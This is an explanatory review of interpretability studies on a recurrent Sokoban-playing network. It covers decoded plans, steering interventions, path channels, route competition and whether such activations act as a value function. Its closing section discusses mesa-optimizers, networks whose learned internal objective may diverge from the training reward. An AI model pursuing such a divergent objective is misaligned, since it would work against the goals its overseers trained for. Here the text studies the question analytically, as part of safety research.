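Bush and colleagues varied the strength of the vectors by multiplying them by a factor $\alpha$. Weak vectors had too little effect, and strong ones also lowered the success rate, probably because they produced activations that the network does not normally encounter. Writing directions into two or three squares of the long route helped when the vectors were weak but did harm when they were strong. These results show which strengths work, but a network that treats each square as either open or closed could produce the same pattern.

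### Helping the agent solve levels it fails

Making an agent take a detour is easier than making it play better, since damage can also lead to a detour. Bush and colleagues therefore built 200 levels like the corridor levels above. The agent solves none of them unaided but most of them with thinking steps. They tried to replace the thinking steps by writing in a piece of the missing plan:

- In the agent-only version, they marked the target at the corridor's mouth as a square that the agent will step onto on its way into the corridor.
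- In the box-only version, they marked the near box for a push out of the way.

Both versions could make the agent solve levels it otherwise fails, but their success depended on the layer. In layer 2, the agent-only version worked very well, while the box-only version did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the box-only version worked much better than the agent-only one. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans in layer 2 or just after it. If the agent is going to step onto the target, a box can't be there, and the network can still correct the box's route in layer 3.

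Such an intervention could succeed simply by delaying the agent. The agent starts one square away from the box, so an edit that made it hesitate for a few steps would give the network extra passes, which alone are enough to solve most of the levels. Random vectors should also cause hesitation, so they are a useful control. Counting the steps before the first push would be a further check. If the edited agent pushes the box the right way without delay, the written plan explains its success.

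### Plans that change on their own

The interventions show that plans influence what the agent does, but Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires the agent to evaluate its plans. The evidence for evaluation comes from watching the decoded plans change, without any intervention.

In one level, the arrows at first lead a box straight down a corridor to a nearby target, which would cut the agent off from another box and target. Within a few passes, a longer route replaces these arrows. In other levels, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target, then redirect one of them. Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as the network evaluating its plans, since it drops those that would fail.

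A network could drop such plans without estimating how good any plan is. It could erase arrows wherever a push is impossible or two routes collide, and let other arrows form in their place. It would then have a workable route but no basis for preferring one workable route to another.

When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the network found a new route in all five of the examples they show. When they removed a wall, which opened a shorter route, the plan switched to it in three examples and kept the longer route in two. A network that kept comparing routes by length should have switched every time. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones. These are a few selected examples, so they can't show how often the network adapts its plan.

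A causal test of evaluation would have to change the evaluation itself. For example, researchers could look for the activations that encode why the corridor route fails, copy them onto a route that works, and check whether the network stops choosing that route.

### When the best probe is not the best handle

In this DRC, box push direction is easiest to read from layer 2 but easiest to change from layer 3. Bush and colleagues found larger mismatches in other networks. In a DRC with nine layers and a single pass per step, the box plan was somewhat easier to read in layer 8 than in layer 6, but interventions worked far better in layer 6. The researchers suggest that several layers hold an accurate copy of the plan, but changing it has an effect in only one of them. In a 24-block network with no recurrence, interventions were very successful in the first block, although the probes read the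 plan more accurately from later blocks.

Both networks needed vectors four times as large as the originals. The results extend the finding beyond one network, but all of these networks keep a grid of activations that matches the board. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary of the study, notes that this structure makes the DRC especially well suited to planning in Sokoban.

### Tests on ordinary hard levels

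Taufeeque and colleagues objected that most of the handcrafted levels don't require long-term planning. They ran their own interventions on 24,000 data points from hard levels in the standard collection. They also used a more precise edit. If $p$ is the probe's vector for a direction and $h$ the activations, the new activations are

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)\,\frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}$$

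The intervention makes the smallest change that brings the probe's score for the direction up to $\alpha$, and leaves the activations unchanged if the score is already higher. It also sets the scores of the other answers to zero. An intervention succeeded if the agent's action changed to match. On the hard levels, no causal effect was visible without this method.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Success, average | Success, best case |
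|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the best case, they tried all three alternatives to the agent's original choice and counted a success if any of them worked. They did this because the network seems to resist pushes that would obviously get a box stuck, and failing to produce one of those shouldn't count against the probe. But three attempts will succeed more often than one even if stuck boxes play no role. At the average rates in the table, three independent attempts would work at least once in 87%, 20%, 16% and 13% of cases, close to the best-case figures. The best-case figures therefore add little evidence that stuck boxes explain the failures.

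The probe for the next box is the clearest evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee control over the agent. It predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but changing its answer redirected the agent only 5.5% of the time. The network may work out which box comes next from the routes it has planned, without using the result to choose its action. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the edit may also have been too small, since it changed only one square and left conflicting information on the others.

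Rewriting the agent's direction worked poorly here, although Bush and colleagues steered the agent this way with success rates above 90%. The difference in tasks may explain the gap. In Bush and colleagues' handcrafted levels, the agent chose between two paths it could walk without pushing anything, and the researchers closed one of them along its whole length. On hard levels, the agent moves largely to push boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from a few small test levels that the network follows its plan for the boxes where it has one and uses the agent's direction as a secondary guide. The later study *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which compares these probes with single channels of the network, likewise found that signals for the agent's moves matter only when it isn't pushing a box.

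The rewritten plan also doesn't last. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped intervening partway through a worse route, the network usually computed a better one and the agent switched to it. In a nearly empty level, they steered a box for four steps, and on the fifth the agent left the imposed route for a shorter one. Bush and colleagues avoided this problem by reapplying the "never" marks at every step. The network evidently keeps recomputing its plan from the board, so a new plan can replace the edited one.

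The box probe correctly predicts at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happen. For comparison, the median solution for the easiest set of levels takes 30 steps. The causal scores don't cover all 50 steps, because the interventions changed the current square and measured the agent's immediate response. The hard-level tests therefore show that the start of the plan drives the agent's choice, but the evidence for later steps comes from decoding.

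### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a loop, returning to where it started without touching a box. This leaves the board unchanged, and in their version of the game the agent loses 0.1 points per step. They recorded 13,702 such loops on medium-difficulty levels, most of which started in the first five steps.

They suspected that the loops give the network time to improve its plan. On hard levels, the decoded plan was less accurate at the start of a loop than at comparable moments outside one (an F1 of 51% against 68%), but it then improved faster (0.96 percentage points per step against 0.60). A plan that starts out worse has more room to improve, so this comparison alone isn't conclusive.

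The interventions on the agent's behaviour are more convincing. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of its early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained agents that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty shrank, standing still replaced much of the looping, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly the same.

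So the extra passes matter more than the walking. The network need not represent that it is stalling. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop reached an F1 of only 31%, compared with 13% for a baseline that always answers yes. Training may have favoured moves that delay an irreversible push while the plan is incomplete.

### A probe for value

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained probes to predict the output of the value head. Probes given a whole layer's activations explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in that output, which makes value one of the easiest quantities to decode from the network. Averaging the activations over all the squares first hardly reduced the probes' accuracy.

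They think the probe is indirectly counting the squares that the agent will still step on. Each step carries the same penalty, so the length of the remaining plan almost fully determines the value. On this account, the value estimate is a by-product of the plan, and its accuracy doesn't show how the network chose that plan. The intervention scores don't include the value probe.

To rank routes, the network would need a value for each one. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such values with probes that received one square at a time. The probes accounted for 41% to 79% of the variation in the value output, but when the researchers inspected the predictions on the board, they saw no pattern in which different plans had different values. They also found no sign that the network holds several complete plans at once. Instead, it replaced one plan with another over time. They conclude, with low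 confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value, though it might compare plans by some other measure.

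## Testing whether path signals in a Sokoban network work as values

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no separate value for each route, but in June 2025 members of the same group reported that the network does have a value function, made up of the same activations that mark out the routes. Their study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examines single channels and the weights between them instead of training probes, so it can explain how a route takes shape and becomes an action in more detail than the chess and maze studies. Its evidence that these activations work as values is much weaker.

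### Reading a route without a probe

Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and the researchers inspected all 96 by eye. They found 20 that become active on the squares from which a box will move in one direction, 10 that do the same for the agent's moves, and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. If a box will move down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of its route and a "right" channel on the next two. Of the other 37 channels, eight mostly mark targets, eight hold the agent's next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

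Some path channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, while others are better at predicting moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push, which transfers to a short-term channel once the first box has passed.

Labels assigned by eye can be wrong, so the researchers also tried to predict each channel's activations from the contents of the board and the moves that followed. For the box channels, the predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.66. Predictions from the board contents alone had correlations below 0.2.

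### How a route takes shape

The network starts a route at both the box and the target. In the "right" channel, for example, it activates a few squares to the right of each box and a few squares to the left of each target, from which a box could arrive.

The weights that the researchers call plan extension kernels then lengthen these pieces. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every square, and these kernels reach only the neighbouring squares. A box pushed right lands on the next square to the right, so the forward kernel activates that square too. A backward kernel extends the path in reverse, starting from the target. The kernels therefore contain the rule for where a box ends up after each push, which is part of the rules of Sokoban.

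Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which produces a turn. These kernels have smaller weights than the ones that extend a route straight, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Several layers hold copies of the path channels, which lets a route grow by more than one square per step. On a 20×20 board, activations spread 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

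Walls, targets and other boxes add negative activation, which stops a route from growing through them. If a route has already run into a wall, the extension kernels carry the negative activation back along it, square by square. This erases the last part of the route, and another can grow in its place. The researchers call this backtracking.

Two routes may also require different moves from the same square. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other through a winner-takes-all mechanism, in which the most active direction suppresses the others until only one is left. Long-term channels are exempt, which keeps the network from deleting a later plan because it conflicts with the current one.

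Finally, the agent's channels copy the box's route, shifted one square to where the agent must stand, and add a route from the agent to the box. Four channels pick out the next move at the agent's position, and another four spread that move across the grid for the output layers.

The weights between directions took on the winner-takes-all pattern of inhibition between 10 and 19 million training steps, within the first 1% of a 2-billion-step run.

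### Erasing and editing the channels

The researchers tested whether the network relies on its stored routes by setting the stored values of a group of channels to zero and recomputing their activations from the observation. The channels could still respond to the board but could no longer carry a plan from one step to the next.

Erasing the stored state of all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 path channels picked at random still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The difference could partly reflect how active the channels normally are, since zeroing a strong signal disturbs a network more than zeroing a weak one. The network still solved many levels without its stored routes, probably because it can rebuild short ones within a single step.

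This experiment shows that the network needs the information, but not that the labels are right. To test the labels, the researchers edited channels on 10,000 moves to try to make the agent take a different action. They counted an edit as a success if the agent took any of the alternative actions they tried.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, spread over the grid | 99.7% |
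| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box moves (2024 study) | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent moves (2024 study) | 20.7% |

The next-action channels score highest, but their score is the least informative about planning. These channels hold a decision the network has already made, so editing them is close to editing the output. The box channels' score is more informative because a route must pass through several more stages before it becomes an action. The agent's channels score lower because the test included moves where the agent was pushing a box, and these channels have no effect on such moves.

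For boxes, the channels barely outperform the probe. The margins of error overlap (±2.1 and ±2.5 percentage points), and the probe was tested on hard levels, while the later study uses medium ones by default. The advantage is much clearer for the agent's moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues called only the box probe strongly causal. The other probes may have given little control over the agent because of how they were trained. Probes are trained to predict future moves, so they give weight to any activation that correlates with those moves, whether or not later layers use it.

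The probes also received each layer's cell state, a second set of recurrent activations that matters much less than the set containing the path channels. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each step reduced the network's performance by 21%, while doing the same to the path channels' set left it unable to solve any level. An edit along a probe's direction therefore changes a mixture of activations, some of which have little effect on the action, whereas editing a path channel changes an activation shown to affect it.

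### Four more networks and a larger board

The main results come from a single trained network. The researchers trained four more with different random starting weights and automatically labelled their channels by how well each one predicts future moves. Every network had short-term and long-term path channels, and all four had similar extension kernels. Most also had the winner-takes-all pattern, though the researchers counted a network as fitting it even if the connections between some directions were weaker rather than negative.

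The automatic labeling method is imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7% for box and agent channels. The replication covers predictions and weights but not the interventions. It therefore shows that training regularly produces this structure, but not that erasing or editing the structure has the same effect every time.

The researchers also tested the network on larger boards. Its output layers only accept the 10×10 grids used in training, so they replaced them with a small probe that picks the same action about 78% of the time. The network then solved many larger levels but failed on some simple ones, such as long zigzag corridors on boards of 16×16 or more. On a 40×40 board, it failed because the path activations faded with distance and the route never grew beyond 10 to 15 squares.

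If weak extension causes the failure, stronger weights should fix it. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the network's recurrent activations by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25×25 and one level at 40×40. They had derived this fix from their account of how routes grow, so its success is good evidence for that account.

The edit scaled all the kernels of that type, not just those of the path channels, and scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well. The main text gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows a 40×40 run at 1.4 in which the plan gets stuck in a loop and the other activations become chaotic.

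### Two meanings of "value function"

The evidence for a value function comes from competition between routes. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, one down and then right, the other right and then down, both had similar activations at first. One was slightly stronger, and the other disappeared within about two steps. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Inhibition through these weights therefore selects the more active route.

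A small lead is enough. Suppose each direction reinforces itself with a weight of 0.5 and inhibits the other with a weight of 0.2, roughly the average weights at the end of training. Ignoring all other inputs, the activations $a$ and $b$ of the two directions change on each pass to

$$a' = 0.5a - 0.2b, \qquad b' = 0.5b - 0.2a$$

Each pass multiplies the difference $a - b$ by 0.7 and the sum $a + b$ by 0.3, so the difference grows relative to the sum. If the two directions start at 0.52 and 0.48, the weaker one falls below zero on the fourth pass. In the real network, other inputs keep the stronger one active.

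Anything that makes one route's signal slightly stronger can therefore decide which route the network takes. In the researchers' level, the two routes were equally good, so the difference in strength can't have come from a difference in reward. The ablation shows that signal strength determines the choice, but it doesn't show that strength measures how good a route is.

Whether path strength counts as a value function depends on the definition. An appendix to the June 2025 version defines a value function, within a search algorithm, as what determines which plan to choose once the search ends. Path strength does this, but the scores that enter a softmax also determine which move to choose, and they need not estimate future reward.

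Backtracking also gives the claim some support. The network passes negative activation back along a blocked route, much as classical planning algorithms pass bad outcomes back to the choices that led to them. In one level, removing the negative activation made the agent ignore a wall.

The researchers also tested backtracking on 512 levels by replacing negative activations with positive ones of the same size. The neighbouring square on the route kept its activation in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activation in short-term channels, such as competition between directions.

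The June version describes the mechanism as passing information back from "invalid or low-reward paths", but the tests concern invalid paths. A network can delete routes blocked by a wall without being able to rank two possible routes by reward.

### A route of 6 steps and a route of 12

Suppose the agent can push a box onto its target in 6 steps or in 12, and the rest of the level is the same either way. It earns 1 point for the box and loses 0.1 per step. Without discounting, the two routes contribute

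$$1 - 6 \times 0.1 = 0.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 12 \times 0.1 = -0.2$$

A value function should therefore assign the short route a value 0.6 higher. It could compute this by spreading value back from the target and subtracting 0.1 for each step. But according to the June version, the path channels do not capture a plan's length at all, so they do not give the short route a higher value for being six steps shorter.

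The network still usually picks the short route. If a route grows by one square from each end on every pass, and each step is a push, the two halves of the short route meet after three passes and those of the long one after six. The completed route then becomes stronger, and inhibition removes the long one before it is finished. The agent behaves as if it had compared the routes' lengths, but the outcome depends on which route connects first. Training may well have favoured this mechanism because short routes bring more reward, but the network doesn't have to represent reward for the mechanism to work.

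The two explanations make different predictions if a long route gets a head start. The researchers built a level in which a box can reach its target by a left route of 13 squares or a right route of 7. Before the first step, they wrote both routes into the network's activations, except for the last two squares of each.

The network completed both routes and kept the longer one, which reached the target with a higher activation. With a step penalty of 0.1, the six extra pushes on that route lower the score by 0.6 points. When the researchers left three squares open on the left route and two on the right, the network chose the one on the right. Both changes affected only how much the network still had to fill in, not the routes' lengths or penalties. The researchers conclude that in this case the network selects whichever valid plan is closer to completion.

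This is the most direct evidence against reading path strength as expected reward, but it comes from one level and two starting states. The network would also rarely reach such a state by itself, because a long route doesn't normally get that far ahead. Even a network that does estimate reward might misjudge a situation so unlike its training.

Activations fade on large boards, which complicates the claim that their strength is independent of path length, because a discounted value would also fade with distance. But on the 40×40 board, the network failed to connect a route to the distant target, rather than assigning the target a lower value. Stronger weights fixed this failure.

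Some of the network's choices also have no obvious connection with reward. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the network chooses in ways that don't match the best plan. The researchers list this as unexplained. These cases don't suggest that the network compared the routes' rewards, but they don't rule it out either, because a value estimate can be wrong and a small change can reverse the ranking of close alternatives.

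The findings that bear most directly on value have the narrowest basis:

| Finding | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Editing path channels changes the action | 10,000 moves |
| Reversing negative activation protects a route | 512 levels |
| Removing negative activation hides a wall | 1 level |
| Removing inhibition leaves both routes active | 1 level |
| A longer route wins with a head start | 1 level, 2 starting states |
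| Stronger weights extend a route on a 40×40 board | 1 level |

For now, the path channels look more like the toy network that only checked whether each value was above 0.5. They distinguish routes that work from routes that don't, but the choice among working routes depends on speed and geometry.

A graded test could change this assessment. A researcher could build levels in which two routes connect at the same moment but one carries a penalty, such as losing a point for pushing another box off its target. If path strength estimates reward, the penalized route should be weaker, and the difference should shrink as the penalty gets smaller. Swapping the strengths of the two routes should then make the agent choose the other route.

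### From "value function" to "a form of backtracking"

The title of the June 2025 version included the phrase "finding a transition model and value function", but the text already made a weaker claim, mostly calling the path activations an analogue of a value function. It argued that the extension kernels pass value information along a route, and that the inhibition then selects the most valuable route.

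The version published at a machine-learning conference in 2026, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, was retitled as a description of planning, and its abstract no longer mentions a value function. The abstract describes the kernels as representing "part of" a transition model and the whole process as planning-like. It also describes negative activation as pruning the last few steps of a route, a form of backtracking, without mentioning reward.

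The new wording fits the evidence better. The kernels encode where a box goes after a push, and the edits to the channels show that the routes affect the agent's actions, but both could be true without the activations being estimates of anything.

In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues still list "sort of a value function" among the things they can identify. They also call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

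### Does the value head count squares?

Unlike the path channels, the value head has to account for the number of steps. A conjecture in the June version is that the value head counts the active squares in the path channels. This extends the earlier idea that the value probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent would still visit.

The conjecture is plausible because the agent's route is already laid out on the grid and the output layers receive the activations from every square, so they would only need to add them up. But the researchers infer it from the network's structure and report no experiment that tests it.

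This would be fairly easy to test. Adding a four-square detour to the agent's route in the path channels should lower the value output by about 0.4, and deleting the detour should restore it. Lengthening only the box's route should change the value less, unless the network also lengthens the agent's route to match. The edit would have to come just before the output layers so that the network couldn't correct the plan first.

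If the conjecture is right, path strength is less likely to be a value, because the network would compute the plan's length only at the output, too late to influence the competition between routes.

### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer, produced by another optimizer, the training process. The concept matters for safety because the network's internal objective may differ from the reward used in training.

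The definition depends on whether the algorithm inside a system searches, and what it searches for, not on how well the system performs. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything, because its designer did the optimizing. The Sokoban network solves more levels when it has extra time to compute, but that alone doesn't qualify it as an optimizer.

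The evidence that the network searches is stronger than it was in 2024, when Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of several plans existing at once. In the level with two equally good routes, both were active before one suppressed the other. The network also extends partial routes from both ends and drops those that fail. This can reasonably be called a search through possible routes, even though the network doesn't list complete plans and rate them one by one.

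The objective is harder to find. The June version concludes that such mesa-optimizers exist and identifies the path channels as the learned value function. It adds that this function differs harmlessly from the training reward by leaving out the penalty for each step. If path strength isn't a value function, this argument loses its main support. The network's preference for the first route to connect comes from how fast activations spread, and no known activation represents that preference as a score.

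Someone defending the claim could argue that the channels marking targets represent the objective. The network finds routes for many arrangements of boxes and targets, so "get the boxes onto the marked squares" describes the goal of its search. Researchers could test this by marking an ordinary square as a target in those channels and checking whether the network plans a route there. Even if it did, the channels would encode where a box should go but not how good one successful route is compared with another.

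Such a search may require little. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from the same line of research, describes a simpler network trained to mark the path between two points in a maze. Its outputs over time suggest that it gives the two endpoints positive values and the dead ends negative ones, then spreads both through the corridors. Where corridors meet, it waits until only one is undecided, then continues into that one with a positive value if any of the others was positive. These mazes have only one route between any two points, so the network never has to rank routes.

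The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too limited to help much in studying more capable optimizers. The Sokoban network is a richer example because its routes compete and its mistakes can be irreversible. However, it won't meet the 2019 definition until someone finds an objective that it represents and uses to score its plans.

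Hubinger and colleagues leave room for a looser standard. They assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. By a looser standard, the head-start experiment shows a learned preference that departs from the training reward, since the network gives up 0.6 points to finish a plan sooner. The behavior could equally be a useful shortcut that fails in an artificial situation, and one level isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.
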